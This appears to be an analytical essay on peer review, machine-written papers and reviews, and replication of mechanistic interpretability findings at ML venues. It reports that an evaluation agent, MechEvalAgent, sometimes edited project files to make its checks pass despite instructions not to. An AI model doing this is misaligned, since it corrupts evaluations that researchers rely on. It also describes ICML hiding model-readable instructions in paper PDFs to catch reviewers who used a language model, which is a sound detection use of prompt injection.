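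A researcher whose paper NeurIPS had desk-rejected called the detector, Pangram, uncalibrated and ran it on papers by the position-paper track's chairs. The papers scored between 24 and 69 percent, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, a news summary. The researcher did not claim that AI had written them. The scores could reflect either mistakes by the detector or the chairs' use of AI to edit their text.

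### What happened to the machine-written papers

Before review began, the workshop's chairs ran two automated screens. One looked for abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily machine-written, and the other checked every bibliography for invented references. One of the chairs then examined each flagged paper. The chairs desk-rejected papers only for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated citations, so a high Pangram score alone was not enough. They desk-rejected 59 papers, or 7 percent of submissions.

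The other 742 went to reviewers. Three reviews each would have come to 2,226, and the organizers had only five weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions.

Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the passages in over 90 percent of spotlight papers. Scores were higher in each lower tier and highest among rejected and desk-rejected papers. The high scores among desk rejections are partly a result of selection, because the chairs had used Pangram to decide which abstracts to examine.

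The difference between spotlights and ordinary rejections is more informative, but it has several possible causes. Inexperienced researchers may rely more on AI for writing and also do weaker research. Single authors, whose papers scored higher than average, may have no colleague to correct their English. Reviewers may have recognized the style and marked down papers whose results were sound. An experiment could measure that bias by having a model rewrite some good papers and sending the original and rewritten versions to different reviewers.

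### Do machine-written reviews favor machine-written papers?

Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the 2026 reviews, and every passage in 17 percent. It had classified almost all the 2024 reviews as human-written. False alarms are unlikely to explain such a large change. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written passages, a human-written review with five passages would have only about a 5 percent chance of being flagged. But some reviewers may have formed their own judgment and only asked a model to write it up.

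Pangram, the company that makes the detector, classified 21 percent of ICLR's 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. It has a commercial interest in finding many AI-generated reviews, and its categories differed from the workshop's, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the workshop's volunteers were apparently not much less likely than ICLR's reviewers to have a model write their reviews.

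To compare scores, the chairs kept only papers and reviews that Pangram classified confidently. A review counted as machine-written only if every passage was, and a paper only if at least 75 percent of its passages were. Machine-written papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from machine-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones.

The 0.74 gap could arise if the two kinds of reviewer happened to get different papers, so the chairs looked at 24 machine-written papers that had received at least one review of each kind. On the same paper, the machine-written reviews scored 1.38 points higher on average and were also more favorable on all four component ratings.

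With only 24 papers, the size of the gap is uncertain. If the differences had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error would be 1.5/√24, or about 0.31, and a 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.7 to 2.0 points. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be half or one and a half times the estimate.

The cause is less clear. Language models may give higher scores to prose like their own, or they may give higher scores to every paper. The second explanation would be better if machine-written reviews also scored human-written papers 1.38 points higher. Reviewers who delegate their reviews may also be reluctant to give low scores they would have to defend. A review that is 1.38 points too high raises the average of three reviews by 0.46, which could easily move a borderline paper over the threshold.

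### How many papers did the workshop accept?

After the decisions came out, researchers gave conflicting acceptance rates for the workshop. Some said publicly that it had accepted fewer than 200 of about 800 papers, which would be a lower rate than the 26.6 percent at ICML's main conference. Another cited a notification that put the rate at 44 percent.

Virtual posters almost certainly explain the difference. The workshop had room for only about 200 posters at the venue, but its area chairs judged more papers than that to be good enough, so the organizers accepted the extra ones as virtual posters. Accepting 44 percent of 801 submissions would give about 352 papers, including roughly 150 virtual posters. If the notification's rate left out desk rejections, the total would be about 326, including roughly 125 virtual posters.

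The workshop accepted 44 percent of submissions, and about 25 percent got a place to present in person. The 44 percent figure is the right one to compare with the main conference, which received 23,918 submissions according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), because ICML's acceptance rate does not depend on poster space either. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that accepted papers could appear in the proceedings without being presented in person. By this measure, the workshop was considerably less selective than ICML.

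The 2026 workshop accepted a much smaller share of submissions than the 65 percent accepted in 2024. The chairs thought many of the new submissions were poor, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that standards rose.

### Does the field need its own conference?

The lower figure led some researchers to argue that mechanistic interpretability had outgrown workshops and needed its own conference. It is weak evidence for that, because it reflects the size of a room. The workshop's growth is a better argument, since two more doublings would bring it to about 3,200 submissions, close to what ICLR received in 2022.

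Organizers also have to compete for a workshop slot each time. ICML received 247 workshop proposals for 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44. Neu and Paquette, in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, wrote that about 70 proposals would have made great workshops. They sometimes had to choose between repeating an existing workshop and letting a new group run one on the same topic. So good organizers could lose their slot through no fault of their own. A separate conference would avoid this and could publish replications and critiques in archival proceedings.

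But a new conference would not add reviewers, and it would attract more careless submissions if acceptance counted for more on a CV. It could also further separate interpretability researchers from other machine learning researchers, which the first workshop had tried to prevent. If many of the 801 papers were low-effort, the total overstates how much good work needs a venue. The stronger reasons for a conference are stability and archival publication, and neither depends on the workshop's acceptance rate.

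Nobody appears to have announced such a conference by early December 2026. BlackboxNLP, which held its ninth edition in Budapest in October, is still a workshop. The closest thing to a new venue is the Alignment Journal, which has its own editorial board and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Researchers can nominate themselves to review a particular paper, which may help match papers with suitable reviewers. But the journal covers AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and much interpretability research may fall outside that scope.

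One forum commenter proposed a separate venue for safety research done with heavy AI assistance. Authors would have less reason to submit such work to ordinary venues, but the new venue would need reviewers willing to read it.

### Naming authors and publishing automated checks

The workshop's chairs think authors should know what is in their papers and be able to defend it. They suggested that venues publish the author names for every submission, including rejected ones, once double-blind review is over. People might submit fewer careless papers if anyone could see who wrote them.

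ICLR already makes rejected authors' names public, and its experience suggests that this is a limited deterrent. Pangram found that several hundred of ICLR's 2026 submissions were fully machine-written, and that more than half the content was AI-generated in 9 percent of submissions. Nobody knows how many more such papers ICLR would have received if it had kept rejected authors anonymous. One researcher replied to the chairs that most of the new authors don't care about their reputation.

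The policy also has a downside for honest authors. If a student's first paper were rejected, the rejection would be public, and reviewers at the next venue could more easily discover who wrote the revised version. TMLR publishes rejected papers but lets authors decide whether to reveal their names. Authors who reveal their names cannot submit a revised version to the journal.

The chairs also raised the possibility of publishing the results of automated checks, such as detector scores and lists of suspicious references. Anyone can check a reference by searching for it, but an author has no comparable way to disprove a detector score. Published scores could also stigmatize researchers who use AI to improve their English, and would encourage others to disguise machine-written text with a few edits.

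NeurIPS went further and used the scores to reject position papers. It desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rules. To appeal, the authors in this second group had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the substance before using AI and had checked its changes afterward. Honest authors can answer a false accusation this way only if they kept earlier drafts, and someone at the conference has to read the evidence.

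ICLR focuses on disclosure instead, and desk-rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without saying so. Enforcing this still requires a way to detect undisclosed use.

### Limiting how many papers an author can submit

TMLR restricts volume directly, after single-author submissions to the journal rose 13-fold in a year. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2, and every submission uses some of it, including desk-rejected ones. The rule comes from Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, who wanted a quota that would not punish collaboration. With TMLR's settings, a paper with n authors costs each of them

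1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/nᵖ)

TMLR chose to allow two papers a year for someone who always writes alone and nine for someone whose papers all have nine authors. For nine papers to fit in a budget of 2, the sum in the denominator must be 4.5 when n is 9, which makes p about 0.54. A paper with three authors then costs each of them

1 / (1 + 0.69 + 0.55) ≈ 0.45

Someone who always writes with two others can therefore submit four papers a year, which use 1.8 of the budget. Active reviewers and editors get twice the budget, which also gives people a reason to review.

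The weakness is that authors can gain credit by adding names. Shah uses a model in which the lead author's share of the credit is 1 for a solo paper and 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 0.55, for a paper with three authors. A lead author would get a total credit of 2 from two solo papers, about 2.2 from four papers that each list two extra people who did nothing, and about 3.2 from nine papers that each list eight such people. Setting p = 1 would remove the lead author's advantage but would also allow fewer joint papers than TMLR wanted.

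Everyone listed on a padded paper must have enough budget left, and the eight extra people in the last example would each use up their whole budget for the year. The same requirement can hurt honest authors, since a student can't submit a joint paper with a supervisor who has run out of budget.

Under TMLR's basic limit, the workshop's most prolific first author could have submitted only two of their six papers if all six were solo work. But about 81 percent of the workshop's submissions came from people who were first author of only one paper, and a quota would not stop someone from submitting a single careless paper. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* mentions that the main association for language-processing research is also considering submission limits, for the first time.

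ICML's main conference has no such formula, but it does target authors who divide one project into many similar papers. Agarwal and colleagues required authors to cite and discuss their own simultaneous submissions on related topics as if they were earlier work. ICML may reject all of an author's papers for a violation. It can do the same for low-quality machine-written submissions, even when a co-author knew nothing about the offending paper.

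### Punishing reviewers who break the rules

ICML also penalized forbidden AI use in reviewing. In its *LLM Policy* for 2026, ICML tried to respect authors who did not want their work fed to a language model while accepting that many reviewers rely on such tools. Some reviewers worked under a policy that banned language models, while others could use them to understand a paper and polish their review. ICML assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either policy was fine.

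To catch violations, ICML hid instructions in each paper's PDF that a language model could read but a person would not normally see. A model that followed them would include two particular phrases in its review. ICML drew these phrases at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases was very strong evidence that the reviewer had given the file to a model. A person also checked every case. ICML put the probability of wrongly accusing even one reviewer at 0.0001.

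*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that 506 reviewers had broken the ban in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing because their own submissions required it, and ICML rejected the 497 submissions involved. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews broke the ban.

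This is much better evidence of misconduct than a detector score, because it does not depend on style and the reviewers had agreed to the ban. But it misses many violations, because a reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the model's answer, and some models ignored the instructions. The method also became public early in the review period, so careful violators had time to avoid it. It does not measure the quality of a review, and ICML did not claim that the deleted reviews were bad.

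The penalties disrupted the review process they were meant to protect. Area chairs had to replace deleted reviews, some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and reviewers who had lost their own papers had less reason to finish reviewing. Co-authors also lost papers because of one person's conduct as a reviewer. Penalizing co-authors gives research groups a reason to watch their members, but it punishes people who could not have known. It would probably also deter fewer people at a non-archival workshop, where authors lose less from a rejection.

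## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares eight disputes over interpretability findings. Times run from the first public version of a claim to the first public criticism.

| Claim | First appeared | Who found the fault | Time | Where the correction appeared | Had referees raised it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 26-head circuit explains how GPT-2 picks a name | Preprint, 2022 | An ICLR reviewer; later Variengien, a co-author | Months | ICLR 2023 version (in part); forum comment | Yes |
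| A network represents the Othello board nonlinearly | Preprint, October 2022 | Nanda | Under a year | Forum post; BlackboxNLP 2023 | No sign |
| Successful edits confirm where GPT stores facts | Preprint, February 2022 | Hase and colleagues | 11 months | NeurIPS 2023, spotlight | No sign |
| Patching a direction can create an "illusion" | Forum post, 2023 | Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues | About 2 months after the preprint | Preprint only | Unclear; the ICLR version claims less |
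| Networks multiply group elements with matrices, or with cosets | Two preprints, 2023 | Wilson Wu and colleagues | About a year | ICLR 2025 | No sign |
| Sparse autoencoder features will be useful in practice | Preprints and websites, 2023 | AxBench; Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 months | ICML 2025 | No sign |
| Concept hierarchies appear as right angles in a model | Preprint and ICML workshop, 2024 | Golechha and colleagues | Under a year | Forum post; ICLR 2025 blog track; the original group's ICLR 2025 paper | Apparently not at the workshop |
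| Claude has a "global workspace" | Anthropic's website, 2026 | Invited commentators | Before publication | Revised paper; published commentaries | No referees |

"No sign" means that the published paper doesn't deal with the objection. A referee may still have raised it without effect.

### What referees caught and what they missed

Refereeing most clearly affected wording and scope. ICLR's reviewer and program chairs got Wang and colleagues to define their task more precisely and claim less for the GPT-2 circuit. Wilson Wu and colleagues stopped saying they had unified two explanations and called their work a step toward doing so, perhaps also because of referees. But there is no evidence in any of the eight cases that a referee supplied the better explanation. Other researchers supplied it later, or the original group did after outside criticism.

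Most of the original measurements held up. Linear probes do confuse black and white discs, and ROME does change a model's answers. The mistakes came when researchers inferred a mechanism from such results. A referee can spot an overstated sentence by reading it, but establishing a rival explanation usually requires an experiment. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that conference reviewers have only several weeks, and finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer.

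That defense fits the group multiplication papers, which needed a new theory, but it fits the Othello and geometry papers less well because the missing tests were simple. A linear probe trained only on Black's turns would have cast doubt on the Othello claim, and a list of unrelated words exposed the problem with the geometry.

The comparison cannot show how often referees catch mistakes. If a referee's objection led a group to abandon a claim before anyone else saw it, the dispute would never have become public. Famous papers also attract more critics, so similar mistakes in obscure papers may still be uncorrected.

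Much of the correction also depended on a few people. Nanda took part in five of the eight disputes, as a critic, an author of the disputed work or an invited reviewer. Critics also needed access to code, networks or data. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which re-examined two groups' results on sparse autoencoders, credits both groups with releasing the necessary materials and notes that most work of this kind is published without them. Researchers who share their materials are therefore more exposed to criticism.

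### Do venues reward rigor or novelty?

These cases are good evidence that venues value rigor. NeurIPS gave the original fact-editing paper a poster and its critique a spotlight. ICML accepted the probing study despite its negative main result. The 2025 workshop said it would reject papers that hid significant limitations.

ICML's reviewers score originality as one of four qualities, and the first workshop listed it first among its criteria. Most of the critiques that main conferences accepted also offered something new. Makelov and colleagues proposed a mechanism for misleading patches, AxBench introduced a benchmark and a steering method, and Wilson Wu and colleagues gave a better explanation of the networks.

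Work that offered only a check or an objection mostly appeared outside conferences. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues' reply stayed a preprint, Variengien's retest of the GPT-2 circuit is a forum comment, and Nanda reported two failed replications in an invited review. Some researchers never submitted such work to a conference, so this doesn't prove that conferences turned it away. But they had reason to expect a poor reception. In *MLRC 2026*, a NeurIPS announcement about replications, the organizers concede that the field's "standard metric of novelty" does not easily reward reproducibility studies. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who sent such a study to TMLR because the journal invites them, but still had to push back forcefully against indifferent reviewers.

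Main conferences have therefore been willing to publish criticism, especially when it also contains a discovery. They have offered much less to papers that confirm a result, correct a number or answer a critique. The preference for novelty probably does more to make modest corrections hard to find than to keep wrong claims standing.

### How much systematic evidence is there?

No one appears to have counted how many mechanistic interpretability findings replicate, or tested whether referees in this field favor novelty over careful evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues, writing about machine learning as a whole, say they drew partly on anecdotes because "peer-reviewed evidence on post-publication critiques is scarce".

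The closest thing to an audit of the field is *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which examines causal claims. It looks for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal conclusion. For example, if patching a direction changes a model's answer, a researcher must assume that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway to conclude that the model normally uses that direction.

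Lin and Liu selected ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on the assumptions that causal claims depend on. Six discussed them partly, and four did not state them at all. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so to some extent. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the score separate from the causal claim.

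One person coded the ten papers, and Lin and Liu say they chose the sample to support an argument, not to estimate how common the problem is. At least one of their judgments is questionable. They coded the GPT-2 circuit paper as having no test that could count against its assumptions, but they list completeness among the assumptions behind activation patching, and Wang and colleagues had tested completeness and reported that the circuit failed the test.

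In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers, but they read only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. That no paper had a section on assumptions is therefore almost meaningless, because an abstract has no sections. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer 57 percent of the time, and the audit's other figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 42 percent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was

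(0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

where 1 would be perfect agreement. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for a causal argument. The range supports their view that the habit is common, but not any precise rate.

Evidence about statistical practice is older or more general. *NIPS* (2018), a review of machine learning papers, found that only 3 percent formally tested a new algorithm against an appropriate baseline and 32 percent gave confidence intervals for their results. The review predates most mechanistic interpretability research, and there seems to be no comparable count for that field.

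*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses made a dead fish appear to respond to social situations. It warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Makelov and colleagues found such a case when they patched a randomized layer of GPT-2. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. These examples don't show how often published explanations fail.

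The largest replication effort covered all of machine learning. In Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* challenge, held in July and August, participants directed AI coding agents to test claims from accepted papers, and an automated judge checked the results. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of 2,226 papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23 percent. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12 percent. Not all of the remaining 88 percent are failed replications, because missing materials and small-scale tests left many attempts inconclusive. The summary gives no separate figures for interpretability.

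### A conference track for refutations and critiques

Schaeffer and colleagues want ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to create a track for papers that challenge published research. Journals can attach corrections to a paper or force a retraction, but large machine learning conferences generally leave corrections to the original authors. Readers can comment on ICLR papers during review, though few people see the comments and no independent expert checks them.

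Referees in the new track would judge whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The criticized authors could respond during review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the new track to the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS set up partly because its usual criteria didn't suit such work well.

The reply to Makelov and colleagues would have suited the track. A referee might have caught its mistake about rescaling, and readers of the ICLR paper could have followed a link to its counterarguments. But whether a critique counts as "significant" depends partly on how much it changes the field's understanding. The reply accepted most of the critics' measurements and disputed what they meant, so a strict referee could still have rejected it. The track would also cover only research from machine learning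 conferences, which leaves out Anthropic's self-published papers.

One objection is that main conferences already accept important critiques, as NeurIPS did with Hase and colleagues' paper. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that critiques often have a harder time in review because referees may not care about the criticized work or may have ties to it. They also acknowledge that a track could attract petty or hostile submissions, and that critiques can be wrong. In one of their examples, researchers reported that a defense against adversarial examples did not work, then had to revise the claim after finding errors in their own experiments.

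A separate track could also backfire. Main-conference referees might start redirecting critiques to it, and the critiques would lose prestige if researchers regarded the track as second-rate. Such papers could then miss out on recognition like the spotlight that Hase and colleagues received.

### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has adopted a narrower reform by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track in 2026. The challenge began in 2018 by inviting researchers to repeat published experiments. The track's first papers are due to be presented in Sydney between December 6 and 13.

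Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors must first get their study accepted by TMLR with its reproducibility certification. The track's committee then makes a light check that the paper fits. Successful, partial and failed replications are all eligible. The papers remain TMLR publications and do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings.

The dispute over AxBench shows how the track could help. Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark's autoencoder test and got much higher scores than the published ones, even without their new selection method. But their paper was mainly about choosing better features. Another group could now write a whole paper about that discrepancy and present it at a major conference.

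Most of the other disputed work would not qualify, because the track covers only papers that top conferences and journals have published since 2025. That excludes the original papers on Othello, fact editing and the GPT-2 circuit, along with everything on company websites. Replications that only confirm earlier results may also be at a disadvantage, because TMLR gives its certification only to studies that add something beyond verification, although NeurIPS welcomes rigorous confirmation.

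TMLR already does the reviewing, so the track mainly adds visibility, and even that is not entirely new. The list of journal papers for the 2026 NeurIPS conference includes 64 from TMLR, one of them about how the choice of inputs and evaluation affects circuit discovery (NeurIPS, 2026). But with an official track, researchers know that a replication can lead to a conference presentation, which may persuade more of them to attempt replications.

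### Continuous public review with shared guidelines

Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers could keep reviewing a paper after publication. Users could question a single plot, post a failed replication or continue someone else's unfinished experiment. They could also propose guidelines for good experiments and debate them using evidence from the site. Software would record which claims depend on which assumptions and notify a claim's followers if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Reviewers would build public portfolios so that their reviewing could help their careers.

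Lan and colleagues use the GPT-2 circuit as an example. Variengien's less favorable retest is in a comment on a forum post, so someone who reads only the ICLR paper will probably never see it. A page about the circuit could put the paper, the retest and any later answer in one place.

Better information would not always change what researchers do. An automatic warning about Hase and colleagues' finding would not have given new information to the group behind a 2025 study of factual recall. The study cited that finding and still suggested that locating facts could help researchers choose where to edit.

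A public review site needs reviewers, but Lan and colleagues say they have not yet gathered users. Researchers can already post comments on forums where colleagues will read them, so they would need a good reason to switch to a new site.

Shared guidelines carry a different risk, which Lan and colleagues describe as a "false sense of rigor" when a study passes a checklist. One of their own examples, an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks, illustrates this risk. The auditors reject a study because it measured only the probability of the label "urgent". They want the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead.

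The GPT-2 circuit paper would pass that check because Wang and colleagues used a logit difference, but both the ICLR reviewer's main objections were about how the paper used that measure. A tick beside "uses logit difference" would have reassured readers about a measurement that needed scrutiny.

Lin and Liu's proposed remedy has a similar weakness. They want every paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions in a numbered section. Authors would have to test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it failed, or state what finding would count against it. Referees of the patching papers would then have had a specific question to ask about dormant pathways. But authors could copy a standard list without thinking, and Lin and Liu accept that reviewers would need guidance to tell a real disclosure from boilerplate.

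### Automated checks of experiments

AI agents can now do some of the checking that referees skip. *The Story is Not the Science* introduced MechEvalAgent, a system that reads an interpretability project's report, inspects its code and runs the experiments. It checks whether the conclusions match the evidence, whether another run gives the same results, and whether the findings extend to new models or data. Each check has a list of pass-or-fail items.

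The researchers tested the system on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, and the other ten were human-written code repositories. Three of the researchers judged the same projects with the same checklists, one person per project:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Failures found by the human judges | 87 |
| Of these, also found by MechEvalAgent | 67 |
| Found only by the human judges | 20 |
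| Found only by MechEvalAgent | 51 |

Overall agreement was above 80 percent. It fell to about 45 percent on average when MechEvalAgent could not see the code or could not run it, which is good evidence that reading a report is a poor substitute for repeating the work. Human judges took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the AI-generated projects and about an hour for the others.

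Some of the problems were serious. One AI-written report said its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. One human-written repository lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper. More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item. This is not an estimate for published research, since most of the projects were AI-generated and many failures were practical, such as missing packages.

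The 51 additional failures may include false alarms. The researchers ran each check three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. If a single run wrongly failed a sound item 5 percent of the time, and errors were independent, three runs would wrongly fail it

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

or 14 percent of the time. The human judges rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped develop it. In early tests, the agent also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. The researchers responded with stricter prompts and restricted file access.

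In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an earlier version of the system, Tan (2025) said that the team did not know how to evaluate the evaluator. *Mechanist* (2026) has a related problem. It describes a test in which three AI systems reproduced 16 recent interpretability papers, and three human experts and two language models scored how reliably the systems worked. Those scores do not measure whether the 16 papers were right.

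Rerunning the code would not have exposed the mistake in the Othello paper, because the linear probe would have done just as badly again. Finding the mistake required someone to think of relabeling the discs. Testing whether findings extend to new cases would have been more likely to expose a problem with the coset explanation, but only if the agent had chosen a group to which cosets could not apply.

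Automated verdicts can also depend on which cases an agent tests. In a Hugging Face post about the ICML challenge, a participant counted 405 claims that the same automated judge had marked as verified in one attempt and falsified in another. One was a mathematical statement about a range of values that included 2/3. An agent that tested 2/3 found a counterexample, while another tested only 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, and its attempt was marked as verified. Anyone who saw only that second verdict would have thought the statement held for the whole range.
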